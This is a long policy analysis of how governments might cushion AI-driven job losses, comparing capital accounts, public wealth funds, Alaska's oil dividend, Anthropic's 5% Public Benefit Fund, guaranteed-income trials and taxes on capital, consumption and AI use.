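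The largest cost of slowing AI would be lost output. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9%, AI raises GDP by 32.4%. If rules to slow AI cut that gain by a quarter, the country would give up output worth about 8% of what GDP would be without AI, more than ten times the estimated $210 billion cost of benefits at 10% unemployment. By these estimates, letting AI spread and supporting the people it displaces would be far cheaper. The comparison is too simple, since nearly all of the extra output in that scenario goes to owners of capital, and benefits replace only part of a worker's pay. It still suggests that strict limits should come only after better income support has been tried and has proved inadequate.

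Enforcement would also be difficult. Employers already ignore much of the law on layoff notices, and companies in New York have not been eager to name automation as a reason for job cuts. A company could call its layoffs a reorganisation, stop replacing people who leave, or hire a contractor that uses AI to do the work.

If Ohio's bookkeeping firms had to automate slowly, their clients could hire a contractor in Ireland or India that used AI freely, and Ohio would lose both the jobs and the profits. The government could try to tax such imports, but accounts sent over the internet are harder to tax than goods that pass through a port. Foreign competition is a much weaker objection in hospitals, schools and local government, where most of the work has to be done near the people it serves. Rules for those sectors would be easier to enforce, but they would protect few of the programmers and customer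 service workers who are most exposed to AI.

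## Capital accounts and public shares in AI companies

Unemployment benefits and retraining help people who live mainly on wages. If AI moves a large part of national income from wages to profits, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, governments could also make more people owners of the companies that profit. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

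In June, Anthropic proposed individual investment accounts, while politicians and AI executives were discussing a publicly owned fund. In October, Anthropic set aside some of its own shares for the public benefit. These ideas differ mainly in who would control the shares.

| | Capital accounts | Publicly owned fund | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the shares | Each account holder | The government, for the public | A company that Anthropic wholly owns |
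| Who decides | Congress sets the rules, and the holder or a parent chooses among the permitted funds | Elected politicians or managers they appoint | Anthropic's board |
| Who gets money | The account holder | Every resident, if the fund pays a dividend | Undecided |
| When | From about age 18 under current rules | Usually once a year | Undecided |

### Accounts that start at birth

Congress created the existing accounts, officially called Trump Accounts, in July 2025. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up. Other children can have an account, but the government puts nothing in it. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year.

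The money must go into low-fee funds that track a broad index of mostly American shares, such as the S&P 500, and can't go into funds that track a single industry. Account holders normally can't withdraw anything before the year they turn 18. After that, mostly the same rules apply as for retirement accounts. Withdrawals are subject to income tax and, before age 59½, usually a 10% penalty. Exceptions to the penalty include withdrawals for college fees and part of the cost of a first home.

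Anthropic wants to make the accounts permanent and eventually open them to all working-age adults. Young people entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI would be eligible first. Holders could withdraw money for retraining, moving house or gaining a qualification. The accounts could also receive shares in AI companies. *Brief #14* from Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing the gains from AI, describes the proposed accounts as similar to Trump Accounts but aimed more closely at AI.

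Workers exposed to AI tend to be well paid, so giving them priority would mean the government gives money to programmers before cooks. Starting with young people is easier to defend, because they have few savings and the job data already show weak hiring in exposed occupations.

### How much an account would be worth

If an account earns 5% a year after inflation, its value in today's money is:

value = deposit × 1.05^years

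A deposit of $1,000 becomes about $2,400 after 18 years but only about $1,280 after five. The last column of the table shows the deposit needed to reach $30,000, half a year's pay for someone who earns $60,000.

| Years until withdrawal | $1,000 grows to | Deposit needed for $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,280 | $23,500 |
| 10 | $1,630 | $18,400 |
| 18 | $2,410 | $12,500 |
| 40 | $7,040 | $4,300 |

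If a bookkeeper gets $1,000 now and loses her job in five years, the money in her account would equal less than three weeks of average unemployment benefits and would cover only about a fifth of the cost of a course like those in the WorkAdvance trial.

A larger deposit of $23,500 for each of the 170 million people in the labour force would cost $4 trillion. Even $1,000 each would cost $170 billion, and most of it would go to people who keep their jobs. If unemployment reached 10%, the same $170 billion would provide $10,000 for each unemployed person. Unemployment insurance is therefore a better first use of the money if the main goal is to protect people from job loss.

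Anthropic concedes most of this and wants the accounts combined with income support. It argues for starting early because the money grows slowly. That argument is good for newborns and reasonable for 20-year-olds, but it doesn't work for a 50-year-old accountant.

Money in a person's own name is also harder for a later government to take back. Britain's experience partly supports this. Britain gave babies born from 2002 an account, usually with a £250 deposit. A new government ended the payments for later babies when it cut spending after the financial crisis, but children who already had accounts kept them. Many then forgot about them, and in 2024 about 670,000 young adults had not claimed accounts worth roughly £2,200 on average. Automatic enrolment and a reminder at 18 would matter as much as the investment rules.

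The best trial so far suggests that accounts help somewhat even before anyone spends the money. In 2007, researchers in Oklahoma began following about 2,700 newborns, half of whom received an account with $1,000. At age four, those with accounts scored slightly better on a measure of social and emotional development, and the gains were clearer in poorer families. Since nobody could spend the money yet, the most likely explanation is that it changed what parents expected for their children. The trial provides little evidence about how accounts would affect adults who lose their jobs.

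The accounts could also widen the gap between rich and poor. At 5% growth, a child whose family adds nothing will have about $2,400 at 18, while one whose family adds the full $5,000 every year will have about $143,000. Connecticut avoids this by investing $3,200 for each baby whose birth is covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Anthropic doesn't say whether poorer people should get larger deposits under its plan, but they should if the aim is to spread ownership.

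### Whether the accounts should hold AI shares

People with Trump Accounts already own some AI shares through index funds, because Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company are among the largest companies in the S&P 500. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, so these funds also include a small indirect stake in Anthropic.

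Financial advisers usually warn against putting too much money into one industry, especially the one a person works in. But AI companies may do well for the same reason that a bookkeeper loses her job, so their shares could work as a kind of insurance for her. Suppose she has $10,000 to invest for ten years. The table compares a broad fund with an AI fund in three invented outcomes.

| What happens | Her job | Broad fund | AI fund |
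|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads and its makers earn large profits | Lost | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| AI disappoints | Kept | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| AI spreads, but competition keeps its makers' profits low | Lost | $15,000 | $4,000 |

In the first two cases, the AI fund works as insurance should, paying most when she is out of work. In the third, she loses both her job and most of her savings. Investors have had similar losses before. The internet changed the economy about as much as its enthusiasts had hoped, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't return to its peak until 2015.

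A modest limit on the share of each account held in AI companies would keep most of the benefit. If AI shares made up 10% of an account and lost 70% of their value, the account would lose 7%. The AI part should also be spread over many companies, including those that use AI well, since nobody knows which will end up with the profits.

Anthropic has a financial interest in these accounts because it sells shares to investors. If the government put $1,000 into an account for every worker and a tenth of that money went into AI shares, the purchases would total $17 billion. That would help Anthropic and its competitors raise money. But Anthropic proposes funding accounts "with equity in AI companies", which could also mean that the companies give the shares away. Their existing shareholders would then bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

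Congress should decide whether it wants AI companies to donate shares or cash to Trump Accounts. Donating shares would require changing the law, since a Trump Account can't hold shares in a single company. Cash donations are already possible. In December 2025, Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion to put $250 into the accounts of 25 million children, most of them too old for the government's deposit. An AI company could similarly sell some shares and donate the cash to the accounts, where the children would hold it in a diversified fund.

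### A fund that the public owns

In a publicly owned fund, often called a sovereign wealth fund, the government holds shares and can pay everyone a dividend. Shortly before Anthropic's June announcement, Sam Altman of OpenAI met Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, to discuss such a fund. It would hold a public stake in AI companies, including OpenAI, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune.

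Altman had proposed a similar idea before. His 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, called for large companies to pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. Over ten years, a company would give up about 22% of its ownership. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper left open how to finance it. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Altman told The Atlantic in May that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough and that he preferred arrangements in which people own part of the gains.

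President Donald Trump raised a similar idea on 10 June, the day of Anthropic's pledge. He told reporters that he would soon meet executives of several AI companies to discuss "giving back" to the public. "If we do that, the public will become very rich," he said. In the remarks that the Associated Press quoted, he did not give an amount or say whether he meant shares, cash or something else.

It is unclear what has come of either conversation since June. Trump's administration had already shown it was willing to own shares in companies. Trump ordered a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and that August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had promised the company. The Intel deal gave taxpayers an asset but didn't pay anyone a dividend. A fund that made AI companies hand over shares, or paid citizens every year, would almost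 certainly need an act of Congress.

At today's prices, no such fund would make the public very rich. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Dividing the whole company among 340 million Americans would give each of them about $4,400, once. To pay people every year, a fund can spend only a small part of its value:

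yearly payment per person = value of the fund × share paid out ÷ population

If the fund pays out 4% a year, it needs $8.5 trillion, nearly six times Anthropic's value, to give every American $1,000 a year. Knight quotes Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, who listed a fund that owns half of all AI shares as one of several options. If AI companies were hypothetically worth $10 trillion, half of their shares would provide about $590 a person each year. The payments would grow with the companies, so the fund would be worth most in the kind of economy that worries Amodei. But he is concerned about people who can't earn a living, and even a fund worth ten times Anthropic's present value would not pay them enough to live on.

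A fund invested only in AI would also have trouble paying a steady dividend. Young companies usually reinvest their profits, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. The fund would have to sell some shares every year, including years when prices were low.

A more serious problem with making the government a large shareholder is that it is also supposed to regulate these companies. A rule that delayed a dangerous model or slowed layoffs would cut the value of the public's shares, and voters who expected a dividend might punish the politicians responsible.

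The government already has some of this conflict, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and so gains when AI companies earn more. A fund could reduce the problem by holding shares without votes, leaving its management to an independent body and gradually selling AI shares to buy a broader mix. Norway runs its oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, in a similar way, with thousands of small stakes in foreign companies. But voters would notice a yearly cheque, so it would still create a stronger political interest in AI profits than a tax does.

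### What Alaska's dividend does

Alaska has paid such a dividend since 1982. In 1976, Alaskan voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Each autumn, nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children, gets the same payment, which has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000.

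Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the Alaska dividend's effect on work in a 2022 paper. Since every Alaskan is eligible, they compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had closely resembled Alaska's before the dividend began. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. Jones and Marinescu think some people chose to work less, while others found jobs because Alaskans were spending more in local shops and restaurants.

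That second effect is important because an ordinary trial with scattered recipients would miss it. But the comparison covers only one state, and the payment is small enough that a family of four getting $6,000 still needs a wage. The results are good evidence that a modest dividend doesn't make people stop working, but weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

Lorenz Kueng found that households spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services within three months. Richer households spent a larger share, which surprised him because they had savings and knew the payment was coming. Matthew Berman found that the dividend has considerably reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans, though the effect has shrunk over time.

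The payment also does some harm. Brett Watson and colleagues examined police records in Anchorage, the largest city, and found that incidents involving alcohol and drugs rose by 14% on the day after the payment and by 10% over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%. Smaller monthly payments might avoid some of the harm of a single large one.

Alaska's experience also shows that politicians can cut a dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, halved it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. The state now uses part of the fund's returns to pay for public services, so a larger dividend leaves less money for schools and the police. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first payment in 1982, though prices have more than tripled since then. To make an AI dividend a dependable income, lawmakers would need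 to write a payment formula into law in a way that later politicians can't easily override.

Alaska also had the advantage of owning its oil, so it only had to decide how much of the money to save. The federal government doesn't own the AI companies and would have to buy, tax or negotiate to get a stake. Alaska used its fund to become less dependent on oil by investing in other assets, while a fund of AI shares would make the public more dependent on AI.

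### Anthropic's own fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic committed 5% of them to a fund of its own, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it gave the effect of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, mentioned its $200 million pledge for research, and wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed".

The fund is much larger than the June pledge. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), from a small website built with Claude, quotes Anthropic's filing for the share sale, which puts the contribution at 846,840,960 shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November:

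846.84 million × $83 ≈ $70.3 billion

That is about 350 times the $200 million. Zinner reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which made the shares worth $75.3 billion. They now make up slightly less than 5% of the company, because Anthropic has since sold new shares to other investors.

The board may add more shares, worth up to 2% of the company, each time the share price reaches a new step. The first step is 50% above the offering price, and each later step is 50% above the one before. The price has to close above the step on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so a brief jump doesn't count. The table assumes that the board always adds the maximum, that the fund gives nothing away and that Anthropic issues no other shares.

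| Share price | Value of Anthropic | Fund's largest possible stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offering price) | $1.5 trillion | 4.7% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | $2.3 trillion | 6.5% | $150 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.5 trillion | 8.4% | $295 billion |
| $280.13 | $5.4 trillion | 10.2% | $550 billion |

Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described these steps as revenue targets, but they depend on the share price. Anthropic also said in its announcement that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. Only the 5% is new, and the rest comes from the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth and a programme in which the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity. That programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, more than two and a half times the $200 million research fund.

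### What Anthropic has given up so far

The $70 billion is a nominal value, partly because selling 847 million shares quickly would push the price down. The more important reason is that the fund is a limited company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have not yet left the group.

In a simplified example, a company has 100 shares, and its own subsidiary holds 5 of them. The other shareholders own 95 shares directly and the subsidiary's 5 through the company, so together they own everything. Their ownership falls to 95% only when the subsidiary gives its 5 shares to a charity. Anthropic's accounts work the same way, since according to the filing, the shares don't count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them.

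Anthropic's board will decide what the fund gives away until the board approves a separate governance structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders control the election of the other three because a company they own holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nobody outside these two groups, including the workers the fund might help, has a formal say in it.

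EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 21 October that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive support. The company said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations". It set no date for a first payment and no minimum annual payout, but promised more details about the fund's governance in the coming months.

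It is also not entirely clear whether stockholders approved the contribution. On 18 October, Anthropic described the 5% as subject to their approval. In the filing eight days later, it stated that it had contributed the shares but did not mention a vote, as Token Runner noticed. The main investors had most likely approved the contribution in writing, which private companies can arrange without a meeting. A false statement in such a filing would expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so the contribution itself is probably secure.

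Critics can fairly say that Anthropic has so far given the shares to itself. Experts in the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said more broadly that the company's structure leaves it wide freedom to judge whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. For the fund, that will happen with the first large gift, when Anthropic's other shareholders start to bear the cost.

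Anthropic replies that this legal form lets the fund give in different ways. An American charity would indeed have trouble sending cash to laid-off office workers who aren't poor, because charities have to serve charitable purposes. But a private charitable foundation also generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. On $70 billion that would be $3.5 billion, more than 17 times the research pledge. Anthropic's fund has no such duty. OpenAI, by contrast, was about 26% owned by a nonprofit foundation after a restructuring in October 2025. That foundation is not fully independent of the company, but it is a separate charity with its own legal duties.

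Anthropic could keep the flexibility and still answer most of the criticism by promising a minimum yearly payout, publishing the rules for choosing recipients, and appointing some people from outside the company to choose them. It could also write into the fund's governing documents its promise that none of the fund's shares will go to lobbying or political donations.

Even a well-run fund of this size could not replace public support. In the extreme scenario, compensating workers in cognitive occupations would cost about 9% of GDP, or roughly $2.8 trillion a year. The whole stake would cover about nine days of these payments at the offering price, or about ten weeks if the share price had risen to the last step in the table.

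The stake could, however, pay for experiments far too large for the $200 million research fund. Paying 100,000 people $1,000 a month for three years would cost $3.6 billion, about 5% of the stake. The payments could cover every adult in 20 towns of 5,000 adults each, so researchers could see how local wages, rents and jobs change when a whole community gets the money.

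## Basic income, public jobs and the taxes to pay for them

If demand for labour falls and stays low, Anthropic proposes first expanding existing programmes. Unemployment benefits would last longer and move towards the same amount for everyone. The monthly payments for basic needs would also reach people who can't get enough hours of work. Anthropic calls this common floor a "natural on-ramp" to bigger changes, including a basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. The description is fair, because a government already paying millions of people the same monthly sum would mostly have to drop the conditions. Amodei also suggests a basic income as one option for a lasting fall in demand for labour.

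Anthropic also wants public money to create more jobs in care, teaching and community services. Many of these fields are short of staff, and AI may take longer to replace people in them. Such jobs would also keep paid work available to people who want it. Anthropic admits that this second reason rests on the value judgment that work gives people something income alone does not.

### What people did with $1,000 a month

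The best American evidence on cash payments of this size comes from a trial that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied the participants, who were aged 21 to 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year before the trial, so the $1,000 payments raised it by 40%.

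In a January 2026 revision, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the larger payments made people 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar of payments, the household earned about 28 cents less. The extra time went mostly to leisure, with no detectable increase in childcare.

*Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, the nonprofit that ran the study, reports a smaller drop in employment, of about 2 percentage points. At the end of the programme, 72% of recipients and 74% of the comparison group had jobs. Vivalt and colleagues' surveys also show a drop of about 2 points, but the records that employers file for unemployment insurance show a drop of 6.6 points. Those records leave out some freelance work, while people may misreport their jobs in surveys. The 4.1-point estimate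 combines the two sources and is probably the best single figure.

Recipients stayed out of work about 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8 months. Their jobs were no better, although some supporters of basic income had hoped that cash would let people hold out for better ones. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but not clearly more likely to start one, and they earned no more degrees overall. They used nearly all of the money to spend more or work less, and saved very little.

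Recipients' well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and for having enough to eat. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

OpenAI had an interest in this study, since Altman has long promoted basic income. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* reports that OpenAI supplied, through OpenResearch, $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments. The results do little to promote the idea, which is some reassurance that the money did not shape them.

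An earlier trial in Stockton, California, had looked more promising. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, compared 131 people who received $500 a month for two years with 200 who did not. They found that the recipients had less mental distress and better energy and physical functioning. But by the formula used earlier for the research fund, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a change in employment of about 15 percentage points or more, so the larger trial deserves much more weight.

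A longer American trial, Baby's First Years, paid low-income mothers $333 a month for six years after a birth, while a comparison group received $20. Its researchers found no effect on mothers' employment, as Vivalt and colleagues note, and in 2025 they reported no clear effect on the children's development at age four. In Germany, the nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen and the research institute DIW Berlin paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, according to results published in April 2025. But with so few recipients, the study could easily have missed a drop like the American one.

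Together, the trials suggest that moderate payments slightly reduce how much people work. They provide little evidence that cash alone makes people healthier or more productive for long.

In the OpenResearch results, the fall in earnings came from people without a bachelor's degree, while graduates' wages showed no decline. This may matter for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. But only about a fifth of the participants were graduates, and Vivalt and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory.

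### If the payments were permanent and jobs were scarce

No trial has taken place in an economy like the one Anthropic describes for tier 3. During the OpenResearch study, the United States was recovering from the pandemic, and employment rose by about 14 percentage points among recipients and 15 among the comparison group. Recipients who quit a job could expect to find another, and they had good reason to look for one because the payments would stop. The payments' effect on work began to shrink near the end of the study, when recipients were searching harder for jobs.

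People with a permanent basic income might reduce their work more than people in a trial, because they would not have to prepare for the payments to end. A 30-year-old who takes a year off during a three-year trial still needs a career afterwards. With $12,000 a year for life, the same person might choose to work part-time permanently, or never start a career that requires long training.

A large trial in Kenya suggests that the length of the promise changes behaviour. The American charity GiveDirectly offered about $22 a month for 12 years to adults in some villages and the same amount for two years to adults in others. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared them after about two years, when both groups had received similar sums. The people who expected ten more years of payments had started more businesses. Neither group worked less overall. Kenyan villagers with very little capital are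 in a different position from American accountants, so the result is stronger evidence that the length of the promise matters than of what Americans would do.

If jobs were scarce, it would also do less harm if people chose to work less. If a cashier quit a job for which 50 people would apply, someone else would take it and total employment would barely change. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) similarly argues that policymakers may not mind if fewer people want to work when there is permanently too little demand for labour. The usual objection to basic income, that it discourages work, is therefore weakest in the economy for which Amodei suggests it.

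The trials provide less evidence about people who have lost a career. Most participants in the OpenResearch study had a job or could get one, and the money supplemented their wages. Someone who depends entirely on the payments might value them far more, or might miss work so badly that the money hardly helps.

### The cost of paying everyone

The United States has about 267 million adults. A basic income of $12,000 a year for each of them would cost

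267 million × $12,000 ≈ $3.2 trillion

a year, or about a tenth of GDP. Dynan and colleagues consider $15,000 for every person, including children, which is still slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone. They put the cost at more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

Taxes on AI companies could not pay for the basic income today. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November. A full year of both companies' revenue at these rates would fund the basic income for less than two weeks. A 10% tax on that revenue would give each adult about $44 a year. A tax on their profits would raise even less, because both have been losing money.

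Even if the AI industry grew, a tax on AI companies alone would not raise enough. To raise $3.2 trillion from a 10% tax, they would need $32 trillion of revenue, roughly the size of the whole American economy. The money would have to come from everyone who gains from AI, including shareholders of the banks, hospitals and factories that use it. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, owners of capital receive 73 instead of 40, on a scale where GDP without AI is 100. A basic income of $12,000 would cost about 10 on that scale, or a little under a third of their gain. Taxing that gain could in principle pay for the basic income, but the gain has not happened yet.

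It is much cheaper to pay only people without work.

| Who receives $12,000 a year | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every adult | 267 million | $3.2 trillion |
| Every adult without a job, including pensioners | About 105 million | $1.3 trillion |
| Everyone unemployed, if the rate were 10% | 17 million | $204 billion |
| The additional unemployed in the extreme scenario | 14 million | $168 billion |

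Ordinary taxes could cover the last two rows. But a government that pays only people displaced by AI has to decide who they are, and nobody can reliably tell which layoffs AI caused. It also has to stop paying them when they find work. If a bookkeeper loses her $12,000 as soon as she takes a job at $30,000, she gains only $18,000 by working, before tax. The government could instead withdraw 30 cents for each dollar she earns, so that the payment ends at $40,000. She would then keep $3,000 of it in the new job, but many low-paid people who never lost a job would have a good claim to the same help.

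Some advocates would pay for a basic income by abolishing existing benefits. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who found that a basic income would direct much more of the money to middle-income households and to adults who are not elderly, disabled or raising children. Poor families would lose out unless total spending rose substantially. As a first response to job displacement, a guaranteed minimum income, with payments that shrink as earnings rise, looks better than equal payments to everyone.

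### Why the tax base would shrink

Even the cheaper versions need revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue now comes from labour. Payroll taxes supply about 36% of the total. Individual income taxes supply another 49%, and roughly four-fifths of that is tax on wages and retirement income.

If the labour share fell, the government could try to make up the lost revenue by raising the tax rate on wages, but people would work less in response. In a technical companion paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the rate that would bring in the most money:

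revenue-maximising rate = 1 ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay after tax. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the rate is 77%, and the tax raises 46% of GDP (77% of 60%). If the labour share falls to 15%, the government would have to take 93% of wages to raise even 14% of GDP. The formula gives the most that wage taxes can raise, and nobody is recommending such rates. That maximum falls towards zero along with the labour share.

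Dynan and colleagues show how much this could cost the federal government. In their most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years, and all of the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. GDP ends up about 35% higher, and federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise have been. Debt is lower by the same amount in a scenario where the productivity gain is half as large but well-paid workers receive some of the extra income. If those workers also received some of the extra income from the larger productivity gain, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

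Dynan and colleagues expect the government to collect about 15% of the extra capital income under current law, compared with about 26% of the richest fifth's income overall. The Congressional Budget Office already expects debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% three decades later. Dealing with that debt would use much of the fiscal gain from growth before any basic income begins.

### Taxes on capital

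Anthropic lists a higher capital gains tax, a broad tax on consumption and levies on AI use as possible sources of money. These taxes differ in who would end up paying and how much they would slow the spread of AI.

| Tax | What it applies to | Who probably bears it | Effect on AI adoption | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | Profit from selling assets | Mostly wealthy shareholders | Small and indirect | Never selling |
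| Consumption | Most household spending | Everyone who spends, including the rich | Very small | Spending later or abroad |
| AI use by households | Subscriptions and other AI services | Mostly users | Slower household use | Free or home-run models |
| AI use by businesses, or computing | Tokens, data centres or AI revenue | Customers, workers and owners | Slower business use | Computing abroad |

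A capital gains tax would reach many of the people who gain most from AI, because the richest tenth of households own most shares. Its main weakness is that investors owe nothing until they sell. An investor who sells shares that have risen from $1 million to $11 million owes about $2.4 million at the top federal rate of 23.8%. If she instead keeps the shares until she dies, her heirs can sell them at once and owe nothing on that gain, and in the meantime she can live on money borrowed against them. Largely for these reasons, Dynan and colleagues assume that the rich pay an effective rate on gains that is only about a third of the rate on their other income.

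If Congress raised the rate without closing this gap, more people would hold on to their shares. Dynan and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholar Zachary Liscow to tax gains at death, along with higher income and corporate tax rates. This would use existing tax rules, so it could start sooner than most alternatives. But revenue from capital gains depends on the stock market, and a monthly payment needs a steadier source. Americans' taxable gains fell by about 70% between 2007 and 2009.

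A tax on capital can also discourage investment, including in the data centres that growth would depend on. Korinek and Lockwood therefore separate the normal return, which investors need to go ahead with a project, from rents, which are any profit above that. A tax only on rents does not deter the project.

Such a tax can let companies deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, investors need an 8% return, and the tax rate is 25%. The deduction saves the company $25 million, so it puts in $75 million of its own. If it gets back $108 million a year later, it pays $27 million in tax and keeps $81 million, which is still an 8% return. If it gets back $150 million, the government collects $37.5 million, which includes a quarter of the profit above the normal return.

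The government would in effect become a partner with a 25% stake, and would also have to share the losses by refunding tax to companies with no profits to deduct them from. A company that spends heavily and loses money, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, might receive refunds for years. That would be hard to explain to voters who had expected the tax to fund a basic income.

### Taxes on consumption

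Capital owners pay a consumption tax when they spend. Most rich countries have a value-added tax. Businesses collect it at each stage of production and reclaim the tax they paid on their own purchases, so households bear the final cost. The United States has no federal value-added tax, although most states tax retail sales.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax while people still account for most of the economy's consumption. They show that a consumption tax at a constant rate works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25% tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, whether the $100 came from a salary or from shares bought years ago. The tax doesn't make saving or investing less attractive, because it takes the same share of spending now and later.

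Americans consume roughly $21 trillion of goods and services a year, so a tax of about 15% on all of it would raise the $3.2 trillion. In practice the rate would have to be higher, since governments usually exempt things like rent and medical care. The table shows what a couple would pay and receive with a 15% tax and no exemptions.

| Couple's spending before tax | Tax | Basic income | Net gain or loss |
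|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 | +$18,000 |
| $160,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $24,000 | −$126,000 |

Consumption taxes usually fall hardest on the poor, who spend nearly everything they earn. But combined with equal payments to everyone, the tax would redistribute money from big spenders to small ones. The $3.2 trillion overstates the transfer between people, since the middle couple in the example just gets its own money back. The tax would still impose a real cost on them if higher prices made extra work less worthwhile. If shops passed the whole tax on to customers, $12,000 would buy only about as much as $10,400 does now.

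A consumption tax is harder to avoid than a capital gains tax because thousands of businesses collect it. Wealthy people could still spend abroad, or delay the tax by saving most of their new income. Tabarrok favours a shift from wage taxes to consumption taxes to help workers, but retired people who have already paid tax on their wages would pay again when they spent their savings. Congress would probably have to compensate some of them.

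### Taxes on AI itself

A levy on AI use sounds like the fairest choice, because it seems to send the bill to the companies responsible. Who actually bears it depends on how buyers and sellers respond. Suppose that a 1% higher price leads AI companies to supply 3% more, while customers buy 1% less. Customers would then bear about three-quarters of a small tax:

buyers' share = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

If customers could easily switch back to human workers, they would bear less of the tax, and some of those workers would gain. Nobody has good estimates of these responses for AI yet.

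AI companies charge many customers by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A fixed tax per token would raise the price of cheaper models by a larger percentage. At $1 per million tokens, it would add 4% to the price of an advanced model that costs $25 per million but triple the price of a simple one that costs 50 cents. Companies could also reduce the tax they owe by redesigning their models to pack more text into each token. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid both problems.

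Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes on households, as a form of consumption tax, but would exempt businesses. Otherwise a law firm that paid the tax on its AI would raise its fees to a builder, who would raise the price of a house, and each price would include hidden tax. But exempting businesses would remove much of the tax base. If households supplied a quarter of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue (a share assumed for illustration), a 10% tax on what households bought from the two companies would raise about $3 billion a year, or $11 per adult.

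A tax on computing would be broader, and large data centres are hard to hide. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution, which would have slowed the growth that was supposed to fund public services. AI companies could also build their next data centres in Canada or the Gulf and serve American customers from there. A tax on AI revenue could instead apply where the customer is, but officials would have to work out how much of the price of an office program or a search advertisement was due to AI.

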